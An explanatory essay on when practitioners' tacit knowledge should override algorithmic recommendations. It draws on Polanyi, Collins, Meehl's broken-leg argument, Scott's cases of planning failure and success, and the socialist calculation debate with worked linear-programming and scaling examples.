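# Practitioners' Tacit Knowledge and Expert Override in Algorithmic Decision Support

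## Recommendations, overrides and tacit knowledge

In algorithmic decision support, software recommends an action or supplies a forecast to a person who then makes or carries out the decision. Farmers get fertiliser rates this way, store managers get stock orders, judges get risk scores for bail and doctors get suggested treatments. These practitioners do the work and know the case at first hand, and they often know something about it that the software lacks. Researchers study when that knowledge should prevail over the recommendation. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that the facts a planner needs are scattered among many people, on the political scientist James Scott's idea of metis (practical skill learned under changing local conditions), and on about seventy years of psychological studies comparing human judgement with formulas.

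In an invented but ordinary case, a maize grower receives a recommendation of 180 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare for a 40-hectare field. The system has a soil map, a forecast, grain and fertiliser prices, and the average yield of the whole field for each past season. The grower knows that two low-lying hectares in the north-east corner had standing water for a week or more in four of the last six springs. The soil map does not distinguish this corner from the rest of the field. Much of the fertiliser spread there never reaches a crop, because bacteria in waterlogged soil turn nitrate into gas and seedlings that stand in water too long die. The grower rejects the recommendation.

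If the corner floods again, following the recommendation would have been a mistake, because it puts 360 kilograms of nitrogen on land that yields next to nothing. Rejecting it can also be a mistake. The spring may be dry, or the grower may cut the rate on all 40 hectares because of a problem in two. The field's average yield already includes the bad corner, so the recommended rate may already be partly reduced for flooding, and a further cut would count the flood twice. Even a grower who is right about the flooding can pick the wrong rate, since the crop needs less nitrogen if it is going to drown but may need more later if it survives and the nitrogen has gone.

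An override occurs when a practitioner replaces the system's recommendation with their own decision, as when a grower spreads at a different rate from the one recommended. Discretion is the authority to override. A grower who owns the land has full discretion, while a hired driver whose employer has locked the rate into the spreader's controller has none. The driver works under an enforced recommendation, which a practitioner cannot set aside, or can set aside only with someone else's approval. The choice between discretion and enforcement depends on how often discretion leads people to reject good advice, how often enforcement makes them accept bad advice, and how much harm each error does.

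### Unrecorded knowledge and tacit knowledge

The flooding corner is private information, meaning a fact about the case that the practitioner has and the system lacks. The grower could state it in one sentence or draw it on a map, and it is missing only because nobody asked. The same grower might squeeze a handful of soil in April and decide that the field will bear a tractor tomorrow but not today. If asked how they decided, the grower may say that it feels right, or may offer a rule that does not match what they do. Both the flooding corner and the soil judgment are local knowledge, but a comment box on a form will collect the first and probably miss most of the second.

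Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, made the second sort famous as tacit knowledge. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example is that we can recognize a face among a million others without being able to say how. Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan leaves open in what sense we "cannot" tell. It might mean that we cannot say everything we know at once, or that some of what we know cannot be put into words at all.

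Polanyi (1966) argued in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that in any skilled act, a person attends to one thing by relying on many others that they do not attend to. Someone feeling their way with a stick in the dark notices the ground at the tip but not the jerks against their palm, which carry all the information. Turning attention back to such clues can ruin the performance, as when a pianist thinks about their fingers and freezes. On this account, asking practitioners for reasons in the middle of their work can disrupt it, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that guided their actions.

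He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and then confirmed it in 1960. A person's failure to give a reason for an override is therefore weak evidence that they know nothing. The experimenters could tell that the subjects knew something only because they had a record of which syllables came before a shock. Similarly, an override that nobody can explain can still be scored if somebody records the judgement and the outcome.

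### Collins's three kinds, and what a machine could capture

Polanyi grouped all of this together as tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins divided it by what prevents people from putting it into words, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he summarised three kinds, relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or it does not occur to them that the other person needs telling. Collins's example comes from British laboratories he visited in the 1970s, which were trying to copy a new laser design. No scientist succeeded without talking to someone who had built one, even with the written sources. Much of what they learned from these conversations was ordinary information that no one had thought to write down. The flooding corner is another example.

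Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard case. Polanyi supplied the physics: to correct an angle of imbalance $\alpha$ at velocity $v$, the rider must steer a curve whose radius $r$ satisfies

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

No rider can use this, but Collins remarked in a 2010 magazine article that a robot with faster reactions might. He concluded that this part of cycling is less tacit than it looked.

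Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals pick it up by living in that group. Collins gives the example of riding the bicycle in traffic, in the same article, which the economics blog Knowledge Problem quoted in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (2010). Riding safely in traffic depends on unspoken conventions that vary by place and change over time. A farming equivalent might be knowing not to spread slurry upwind of the village on the day of a funeral, and knowing on which other days to hold off for similar reasons.

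Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but not collective tacit knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. He adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. So when a practitioner says "I can't explain it," listeners can't tell from that alone which kind is involved.

There is a little evidence on how much tacit knowledge is relational, somatic or collective. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry described a study in which he and his colleagues filmed routine consultations, then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had merely failed to notice during the visit. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice, which may be somatic. One patient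 was satisfied because the doctor was kinder than the last one, a judgement that rests on a collective sense of what counts as kind in a doctor. The method favours what people can put into words when prompted, so it probably overstates the relational share. Even so, the study suggests that people can put a good deal of their "intuition" into words when asked fairly simple questions.

Relational knowledge can mostly be captured by asking for it or installing a cheap instrument, such as a water-level sensor in the north-east corner. Somatic knowledge can often be replaced by measurement. Henry imagined a patient whose rash depends on small changes in temperature and antibody levels that no one can feel, and a machine that tracks both and predicts the rash. In a more ordinary case, a probe can measure much of what the grower's hand detects about soil moisture, but it doesn't supply the threshold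 for driving on the field.

Trained models learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rule. In a review that appeared shortly after Collins's 2010 book, Henry thought that a machine probably could not reliably recognise a rash that changed shape and place. Neural networks trained on labelled photographs now do this sort of task, and they also recognise faces, Polanyi's own example of what cannot be told. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that neural networks undergo something much closer to human socialisation than older programs did, whose rules came from interviews with experts. He thinks they still lack the early upbringing in which people acquire a moral sense.

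Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, attribute the remaining gap to knowledge that experts share in speech. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the orthodox design of their detectors. Although it looked professional and came from a physics professor, they declined to pursue it because they did not know the journal or the author, and because of things about its style that they had trouble specifying. Collins and Thorne argue that experts form such judgements mainly by talking to one another in closed groups, and that language models, which learn from written text, cannot or currently do not have access to that talk. The claim that they currently lack access seems better founded than the claim that they cannot have it, since a cooperative could supply some of the missing speech by recording and transcribing its agronomists'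 phone calls.

Whether a person can state what they know is a poor guide to whether a model can learn it. Thornton makes a related philosophical argument. He objects that Collins conflates a person's knowledge of a task with the task itself, and that a robot cyclist changes nothing about how a human rides. A model depends on records that link the relevant signs to outcomes. Faces are hard to describe, for example, but a model can learn to recognise them because there are plenty of photographs. The flooding corner is easy to describe, but if it appears in no data set, a model can't learn about it by training on other fields.

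Thornton's second objection is that tacit knowledge must actually be knowledge. Some of the laser builders succeeded because they copied a short electrical lead from an existing design, without knowing that the lead's inductance mattered. Thornton doubts that any of them knew anything about the lead; they had copied a feature that happened to work. Similarly, a grower who follows a parent's rate on a certain field may have a good rate without knowing when to depart from it.

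### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists asked how good expert judgement was. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two methods of prediction in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines them by how they use a given set of data about a person, such as test scores and life history. In the clinical method, someone considers the data informally, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical or statistical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction. For the 1954 book, Meehl had only about twenty studies comparing the two, and he concluded that they strongly favoured the statistical method.

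William Grove and four colleagues pooled the much larger literature in 2000. They collected 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinical and mechanical predictions of the same outcome, such as a diagnosis, job performance or reoffending, and converted the results to a common scale. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinical prediction did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest the two were close. The judges' experience made no consistent difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, which counts against the view that insight comes from meeting the person.

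This is strong evidence about how well people combine information, but weaker evidence about overrides. The studies mostly compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, whereas the grower sees the recommendation before deciding whether to depart from it. The grower also claims to know an extra fact, not to be better at weighing the shared ones.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's example of the extra fact, an equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation. A broken-leg cue is a rare fact outside the model that is enough to make its prediction wrong in one case.

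Meehl returned to the broken-leg example in 1957 and explained why it is so persuasive. A fracture is an objective fact that anyone can check. It almost always keeps people at home, its effect hardly depends on anything else about the person, and the prediction requires no doubtful theory. He thought that the hunches clinicians actually used to overrule a formula seldom met these conditions. The grower's corner meets some of them. Standing water there this morning is nearly as good a reason to override as a broken leg, but knowing that the corner floods most springs is not, because that is only a probability and the effect of flooding on the best rate depends on when the water comes and how long it stays.

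In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Every patient and every field has some peculiarity that can seem like a reason to override. Real exceptions are rare, so even with a modest rate of false alarms, the false ones outnumber them. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 are real exceptions. A practitioner who spots 9 of the 10, but also sees an exception in a tenth of the other 990, makes 9 justified overrides and 99 unjustified ones.

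Such a practitioner is not necessarily doing harm, because the two errors can have very different costs. If a share $p$ of overrides is justified, each justified one gains $G$ on average and each unjustified one loses $L$, overriding beats following the recommendation when

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

With 9 justified overrides out of 108, $G$ has to be more than eleven times $L$. That could well be true for a nurse who stops a drug the patient might be allergic to, but it is less likely for a grower who slightly reduces a fertiliser rate. If the practitioner became choosier and raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of ordinary cases, nearly half of the overrides would be justified, and $G$ would need to be only slightly larger than $L$. How choosy people can learn to be depends partly on whether their work has regular patterns and gives them prompt feedback.

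These quantities have to be estimated from outcomes, not inferred from a practitioner's experience or confidence. The aim is to find out in which cases, and for which people, an override gives a better result than the recommendation would have given in the same case. For the grower, that means comparing the profit from the corner at the grower's own rate with the profit at 180 kilograms, over enough wet and dry springs to tell luck from skill, and then doing the same for the neighbours.

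## Planning schemes that set local practice aside

A grower who has to spread the recommended rate on a corner of a field that floods wastes a few hundred kilograms of nitrogen. Governments have enforced recommendations on whole populations, telling them where to live, what to plant and how much grain to hand over, and some of those schemes ended in mass death. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives the best-known account of why such schemes fail. His explanation involves both knowledge and power. A failure that seems to come from ignoring expertise may have resulted mostly from force, false reports or what officials stood to gain.

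### Scott's argument

Scott begins with legibility, the simplification that lets a central office count, compare and direct local life. Officials of early modern states knew little about where people lived, what they owned or what their land yielded, and as outsiders they could hardly follow local customs of naming, measuring and landholding. So they introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. Scott compares the result to a modern beehive, whose removable frames let a beekeeper inspect the colony and take honey without destroying it. He does not object to legibility itself, because the registers that serve tax collectors and recruiting officers also make public-health measures and poor relief possible.

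A register holds only what interests the official. The danger grows when planners treat that thin record as a design and rebuild the forest or the village to match it. Scott calls the confidence behind this high modernism, a faith that experts can redesign nature and society on scientific lines. He calls it a faith because its followers borrowed the prestige of science without its doubts, and because they tended to judge a farm or a city by how orderly it looked. Scott holds that a full-blown disaster requires legibility, high modernism, an authoritarian state that can force the design on people, and a society that war, revolution or economic collapse has left too weak to resist. He thinks the same ideas could even spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

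Scott uses metis, the practical knowledge that people gain only by doing the work, to explain what makes these plans bad. His clearest illustration is the work-to-rule strike. Workers stay on the job but follow every regulation to the letter, and production nearly halts because it depends on improvisations that no rulebook contains. Scott concludes that a formal scheme is parasitic on informal practices that it could not create and that its designers do not acknowledge. Planners who suppress those practices therefore damage their own plan, and people who stop using a skill also stop passing it on.

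Soviet industry depended on informal work in a similar way. A central office allocated materials to each factory, but deliveries often came late or not at all. Managers relied on fixers called *tolkachi*, or "pushers", who traded favours and spare stock to get the materials the factory was due. East German factories had their own "fixers and traders", and Scott credits Birgit Müller's study of them with helping him see how the planned and informal economies sustained each other. The output that fixers made possible then appeared in official figures as an achievement of the plan.

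The work-to-rule strike proves that the written rules are incomplete, but some unwritten practices may not be useful. A Soviet fixer who got hold of scarce steel for one factory might have left another without any. Scott accepts something like this. He writes that practical knowledge is often bound up with domination and monopoly, and that he is not arguing against all planning. He claims that formal schemes need some of the practical knowledge that planners tend to dismiss. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle which practices a planner should keep.

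### German forests

Scott opens with the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800, when they faced a growing shortage of wood and wanted a steady income. In one early survey, assistants walked through a sample plot with boxes of colour-coded nails and marked each tree with the colour for its size class. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each class the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each class contained, and a forester could use the resulting tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest from his office. Foresters then began planting forests that matched the tables, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows on cleared ground. An inexperienced crew could manage such a forest by following standard rules, so the work required much less discretion.

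The foresters assumed that they could ignore everything except the yield of the chosen tree and the cost of growing and cutting it. Peasants lost most of the grazing, fodder, kindling, resin and medicines that the old forest had provided. As a timber business, the scheme did extremely well for the first rotation of Norway spruce, which could last eighty years, but the second planting grew badly. The first trees had apparently lived off soil that the mixed forest had built up over centuries, and the foresters had cleared away the dead wood and underbrush that renewed it. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

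This fall is hard to blame on lost local knowledge. In Scott's account, nobody in 1800 understood how fungi, insects and rotting wood kept the soil fertile, and he writes that scientists still do not entirely understand it. A peasant who knew that elm leaves make good winter fodder could not have warned anyone about spruce yields a century later. At most, the peasants lived with a forest that lasted, without knowing why it did, much like Collins's laser builders with their short lead. The peasants did know what the forest was worth to them, but officials left that out because it brought in no revenue.

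The estimate also compares later spruce with the first spruce, not with the mixed forest before it, so the later plantations may still have produced more saleable timber than the forest they replaced. The loss also came very late. To a forester who discounts future income at 2 per cent a year, losing a quarter of a harvest eighty years from now costs about as much as losing a twentieth of one today. The planners' narrow aim and the eighty-year wait for feedback explain most of what went wrong. German foresters eventually noticed the problems. They put up nesting boxes to replace hollow trees and reintroduced spiders and ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended, but they kept planting a single species.

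### Villages in Tanzania

Between 1973 and 1976 President Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million rural Tanzanians into new villages. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, DeLong's (1999) review of Scott's book, quotes Nyerere's reasons. Nyerere argued that the state could not bring schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity to scattered homesteads, and that farmers who lived apart could not share tractors. This was a reasonable argument about delivering services, but the planners also assumed that land beside a road would be as good as the land people had chosen for themselves. Nyerere added that it might be necessary to make farmers grow a set acreage of some crop until they saw that it paid.

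The farmers knew which soils suited their crops, and they lived close enough to their fields to watch for pests. Herders knew they had to spread their cattle over a wide range. Scott, as DeLong quotes him, lists what happened when officials overrode this knowledge. They put some people on poor soils on high ground and others on unfamiliar land near all-weather roads. Many cultivators lived too far from their fields to guard them. Crowding encouraged cholera and livestock epidemics, and herding cattle to a single village ruined the surrounding range.

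Local knowledge and coercion are hard to separate here. Much of what the farmers knew about the land they had left was useless on land they had never worked. But force allowed the mistake to spread. If families could have refused a site, those facing bad soil would mostly have stayed where they were, and officials would have learned which sites were bad. Some people managed a kind of unofficial override by fleeing, smuggling or dragging their feet, and Scott thinks this made the policy less destructive than it might have been. The extent of the damage is hard to judge. A drought and a jump in oil prices hit Tanzania in the same years, so a poor harvest is weak evidence against the villages.

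### Grain quotas in China

The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. Historians and economists broadly agree that the harvest fell in 1959 and that the state then took too much of it. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that mass starvation also required a very unequal distribution of food among rural areas. They calculated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. By their deliberately generous estimates, people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child growth.

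Death rates did vary far more between provinces in those years than in others. They were also higher where people produced more grain per head, a pattern that Meng and colleagues found only in the famine years. They explain it by the way the government set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, from a target based on past production, and tried to take whatever the region would not need to keep its workers productive. In simplified form, if a region's target is $T$ per person and the government means to leave $c$, it takes $T-c$. When the actual harvest is $Y$, the region keeps

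$$R = Y-(T-c) = c-(T-Y).$$

The whole shortfall comes out of the region's own food. Suppose one region expects to harvest 500 kilograms per person and another expects 300, and the government plans to leave each with 250 by taking 250 from the first and 50 from the second. If both harvests come in 15 per cent low, the more productive region keeps 175 kilograms and the poorer one 205. Had officials taken the same total after seeing the harvests, they could have left each region with 190.

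To test this, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's target from its past production and growth, and compared it with the harvest. Provinces whose harvests fell further short of the target had higher death rates, even after allowing for how zealously they had pursued the Great Leap Forward, the government's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming. By a rough calculation, the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. False reporting could have produced the same pattern if officials in the worst-hit places had exaggerated their harvests most. Meng and colleagues therefore reconstructed production from weather, land suitability and other data that officials were less likely to have manipulated. They also used a second measure of the famine, the number of people born in each county around those years who were still alive in 1990. The pattern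 held in both checks. Their main sample covers only 19 provinces, but they found a similar relationship across counties.

Local people knew the size of that year's harvest. This information was private but not tacit, since a county could have sent it to Beijing as a single number. Poor communications and political tension kept the government from adjusting quotas to it. Local leaders also had reasons to exaggerate the harvest, and the central government later blamed them for doing so. Another study, by Kung and Chen, attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths to political radicalism among officials. Coercion left peasants no other escape, because the state had banned private grain stores and private trade and kept them from leaving.

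Letting local officials cut the quota after a bad harvest might have saved many lives, but some of those officials were inflating the figures. The government eventually reduced the danger more crudely, by lowering its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, and otherwise left the procurement policy largely as it was. Production per head later dropped by 5 to 10 per cent several times without another famine. Those drops are an imperfect test because none was as large as the 15 per cent of 1959, but they suggest that a rigid rule is much less dangerous when it leaves people a wide margin.

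### Water temples in Bali

Farmers on Bali's rice terraces belong to *subaks*, local groups that share a water source and agree on planting dates. The subaks coordinate through a network of water temples. In the 1970s the government's Green Revolution programme brought in high-yielding rice, and its planners ignored the temple schedules. Many farmers began planting continuously and at different times. According to the anthropologist Lansing, pests destroyed up to half of the crop in the late 1970s.

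The schedules had balanced the risk of water shortage against the risk of pests. If neighbours all plant together, their water demand peaks at the same time and the farmers downstream may run short. If they plant at different times, pests can move from field to field because there is always a crop growing nearby. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) models this trade-off with two farmers, each of whom could harvest 1 in perfect conditions. Water shortage reduces the downstream farmer's harvest by $\delta$ when they plant together, and pests reduce each farmer's harvest by $\rho$ when they do not.

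| Planting | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | $1$ | $1-\delta$ | $2-\delta$ |
| At different times | $1-\rho$ | $1-\rho$ | $2-2\rho$ |

Planting together gives the larger total whenever $\rho>\delta/2$. The upstream farmer always prefers it, but the downstream farmer prefers it only when $\rho>\delta$. When $\rho$ is between $\delta/2$ and $\delta$, somebody has to persuade the downstream farmer, and the obvious offer is more water, so upstream farmers have a selfish reason to share. When Lansing and colleagues asked 150 farmers whether pests or water shortages were worse, those upstream worried more about pests and the others more about water.

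Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a larger simulation of the rivers, the rice and the pests, and compared it with records from 85 per cent of the 172 subaks on two rivers. Lansing reports that the simulation matched most of the variation in yields. In a teaching exercise by SESYNC, an American environmental research centre, students run a similar model and find that only an intermediate scale of coordination keeps both pests and water under control. Pests spread when every subak chooses its own planting schedule, and the water runs out if the whole watershed plants at once.

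The temples could have been useful without anybody having worked all this out. In the 2017 model, 10,000 simulated farmers start with random schedules, and each copies whichever close neighbour had the best harvest. Within ten planting cycles, or about five years, average harvests come close to their maximum, and the patches of synchronised fields resemble those in satellite images. Simple copying could therefore have produced the system, though the model does not show that it did. If it did, much of the knowledge was in the arrangement between farmers, and no interview with a single farmer would have recovered it. A single farmer's override would not have helped much either, because someone who returned to the old planting date alone would still have had the neighbours' pests.

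According to the National Science Foundation, the American agency that paid for the research, Lansing tried to tell development officials that the temple rituals were a working system of ecological management, but they persisted with their plan. They acknowledged the harm it had done only after the simulation favoured the temples.

In 1988–89 Lansing's students collected data from ten subaks that grew high-yielding rice on a synchronised schedule. The first crop, a variety called IR 64, averaged 6.5 tonnes per hectare and lost less than 1 per cent to pests, so the new seeds were not the problem. The schedule accounts for only part of the improvement since the late 1970s. IR 64 resists the brown planthopper, the main pest, better than many earlier varieties did, and Indonesia had banned dozens of insecticides on rice in 1986, partly because they killed the insects that eat planthoppers. Still,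 of the four cases, this is the clearest example of damage caused by ignoring a local practice. Government policy had pushed the farmers off their schedules, but there was no mass violence, and the harm was to the harvest the planners were trying to increase.

### Central programmes that worked

Some central programmes that displaced local practice have also done enormous good. In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox, it estimated that the disease infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. In parts of Africa and Asia the vaccine replaced variolation, an old practice in which healers deliberately infected people with material from smallpox sores. Variolation usually protected the patient, but it could start an outbreak.

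The smallpox eradication campaign relied on local people mainly to find the sick, while its central planners chose the remedy. Vaccinators showed villagers and schoolchildren picture cards of the rash, asked whether they had seen it, and vaccinated everyone around each case. In the last years, some teams in South Asia also vaccinated people by force. The campaign still succeeded, so coercive schemes do not always fail.

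High-yielding crop varieties had a similarly large effect, raising yields in developing countries by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, according to a 2021 estimate by the economists Gollin, Hansen and Wingender. Farmers who doubted a new seed could often try it on one plot and see the result a few months later. Even in Bali, where the planners were wrong about when to plant, the breeders were right about the rice.

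Meng and colleagues note that infectious disease killed relatively few people during China's famine, and that historians attribute this partly to DDT and the government's earlier public-health measures. The same authoritarian state therefore ran a successful disease programme within a few years of a grain programme that contributed to millions of deaths.

These successes share some features that the failures mostly lack. A smallpox vaccine works much the same way in every village, whereas a good planting date depends on the neighbours and the river. A vaccinator or a farmer trying new seed also sees the result within weeks or months, while a Prussian forester had to wait eighty years. The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, suggests that pace matters too. He contrasts Western farmers, who added scientific methods one at a time and saw how each worked, with Tanzania,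 which got everything at once. He also gives a counter-example, Japan's Meiji Restoration, which changed almost everything at once and succeeded.

### What a collection of failures can show

Scott chose cases that had gone badly, and Alexander complains that this selection unfairly favors Scott's argument. By Alexander's account, Scott concedes that people in the crowded old cities died young of cholera, that scientific farming multiplied harvests, and that modern timber plantations seem to do well. Scott also grants that some metis is no loss, such as knowing how to make fire with flint once matches are cheap.

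We cannot learn from failures alone how often ignoring local practice leads to failure. Suppose that a hundred programmes ignored local practice and twenty failed, while another hundred respected it and twenty also failed. A writer who collected the first twenty failures would have twenty vivid stories about ignored knowledge, although ignoring it had made no difference to the odds. To see this, the writer would also need to look at programmes that ignored local practice and succeeded, and at programmes that respected it and failed.

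Failures can test Scott's claim that a full-blown disaster requires all four of his conditions. A single such disaster in an open society with strong civic groups would count against it. But the test is fair only if researchers choose disasters without first checking whether they fit the claim, and "full-blown" is vague enough that counterexamples could be excluded. The claim also does not establish how likely a disaster is once all four conditions are present.

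Individual histories can still establish how a scheme went wrong. Researchers can check what happened to the soil under the second spruce crop, or how pests moved between Balinese fields, regardless of how Scott chose his examples. DeLong thinks Scott's central argument is right and that Hayek had already made it. He accepts the evidence against central planning, but not Scott's further claim that large firms destroy metis in the same way. He sees practical skill throughout modern business, from supermarket checkouts to airline cockpits, and expects firms that ignore it to lose out to competitors that don't.

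Most of the evidence also comes from farming and resettlement, where soil, water and neighbours differ from one place to the next and people have had generations to adjust. Local knowledge ought to be unusually valuable there, but a judge setting bail or a manager ordering shampoo may not have anything comparable. The Chinese study is more informative about the size of the harm. Meng and colleagues compared provinces that suffered badly with provinces that did not, and famine years with ordinary ones, so they could estimate the quotas' share of the deaths. A similar estimate for central planning in general would require a list of schemes compiled before their results were known, so that it included the unremarkable ones that worked.

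## Whether better data and computing solve the planner's knowledge problem

Beijing fixed its grain quotas in advance partly because it could not find out each region's harvest in time. A government could now estimate harvests from satellite images within days. If central planners failed mainly because they lacked data and computing power, new technology should eventually let them succeed. Economists have argued about this since 1920 in the socialist calculation debate.

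### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, began the debate by arguing that socialism would abolish prices it needed. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. A planner then has no common unit for comparing a railway that needs a lot of steel with a canal that needs a lot of labour. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel, tell managers to treat it as given, and then raise it if steel ran short or lower it if steel piled up.

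In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no planner ever has all the facts needed to work out the best use of resources, though he granted that a single mind with those facts could do it by logic alone. This is the knowledge problem. Many people each hold a few of the facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. A central office can ask for statistics, but compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. The facts also keep changing, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in at once. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to "the man on the spot".

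That person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought that prices supplied the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Hayek's problem combines four tasks, and computing affects each differently. A planner has to collect scattered facts, compute a plan from them, get people to report truthfully, and use knowledge that people can't put into words.

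### Collecting the facts

Firms can now easily collect several of the kinds of local information Hayek used as examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a distant head office can now track surplus stock and half-empty lorries better than a local shopkeeper can. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its software was generating replenishment orders for each store, and central managers decided what each one stocked. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a system to tell shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. These cases show that firms centralised decisions once they had the data, but not that every shop did better as a result. Sales records also miss some local facts, such as what customers would have bought if the shelf had not been empty.

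Somebody also has to choose the categories for the data. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who worked out how to compute an optimal plan, complained that the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of national production were too coarse for planning. Each figure covered a huge range of goods. A planner who sees only a total for winter coats can't tell that Smolensk has run out of large ones. Finer categories fix this but make the plan harder to compute.

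*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computerised planner with two simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 industries. On an index of harm that includes shortages, inequality and pollution, the planner averaged 0.10 and the markets 0.31 and 0.27. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The program assigns 140 firms to industries at random and lets no new firm enter, so in a typical run 61 industries have no producer. The planner estimates demand to within about 3 per cent and is given every industry's capacity and input requirements. Because the program supplies nearly everything Hayek said a planner could not obtain, the result is not evidence on whether a real planner could obtain it.

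### Computing the plan

Kantorovich's method was linear programming. A planner chooses quantities $x$ of every product to get the most value without using more of any resource than there is:

$$\max_x \; c^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b,\; x \ge 0.$$

Here $c$ lists the value of each product, $A$ the resources that each one uses, and $b$ the resources available. Suppose a mill has 100 hours of labour and 220 units of cotton. A sheet takes one hour and four units of cotton and is worth 5. A towel takes one hour and one unit and is worth 2. The best plan is 40 sheets and 60 towels, worth 320. One more hour of labour or one more unit of cotton would add 1 to that value. Economists call these figures shadow prices. They can serve as the prices that Mises said a planner would lack, because the planner can use them to value each resource without anyone trading it.

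The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how this would scale to a whole country, in his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). With $n$ products, $m$ constraints and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the best guarantee he knew put the number of arithmetic steps in proportion to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^2\,\log(1/\epsilon).$$

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of products, $n$, the computation needed to find a plan grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a less precise plan saves little time, because the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of the error.

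In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products, counting each type of ball-bearing and size of shoe separately. Shalizi noted that good commercial software on a desktop machine could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and he assumed one second to favor the planner. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different products. With a thousand places, the plan has 12 billion variables. Because solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, it would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

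On this scaling, a computer a thousand times faster would finish the plan in a year. If computing speed doubles every eighteen months, reaching that point takes about fifteen years. A plan that takes a year to compute would still be useless for replacing a supplier who failed this morning, and computing one in a day would require computers several hundred times faster again. A thousandfold increase in speed also lets a computer handle only about seven times as many variables in the same running time.

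The thousand years may be far too pessimistic, because the formula gives an upper limit that covers the hardest possible problems. Taken literally, it implies about $6 \times 10^{24}$ steps for 12 million products, which would take a machine doing 100 billion steps a second about two million years. Desktop software solved a problem of that size in minutes because in most practical problems each constraint involves only a few of the variables. Shalizi starts from that practical time but extrapolates at the worst-case rate. He acknowledges that special structure could help, but doubts that an economy would split into separate problems, since all production needs labour. However, the calculation could be much easier than the limit suggests even if the economy did not split completely. Fernández Salguero solved a sparse system of 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second. This is only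 weak support, because the program calculated how much each industry must produce with fixed production methods and did not search for the best plan.

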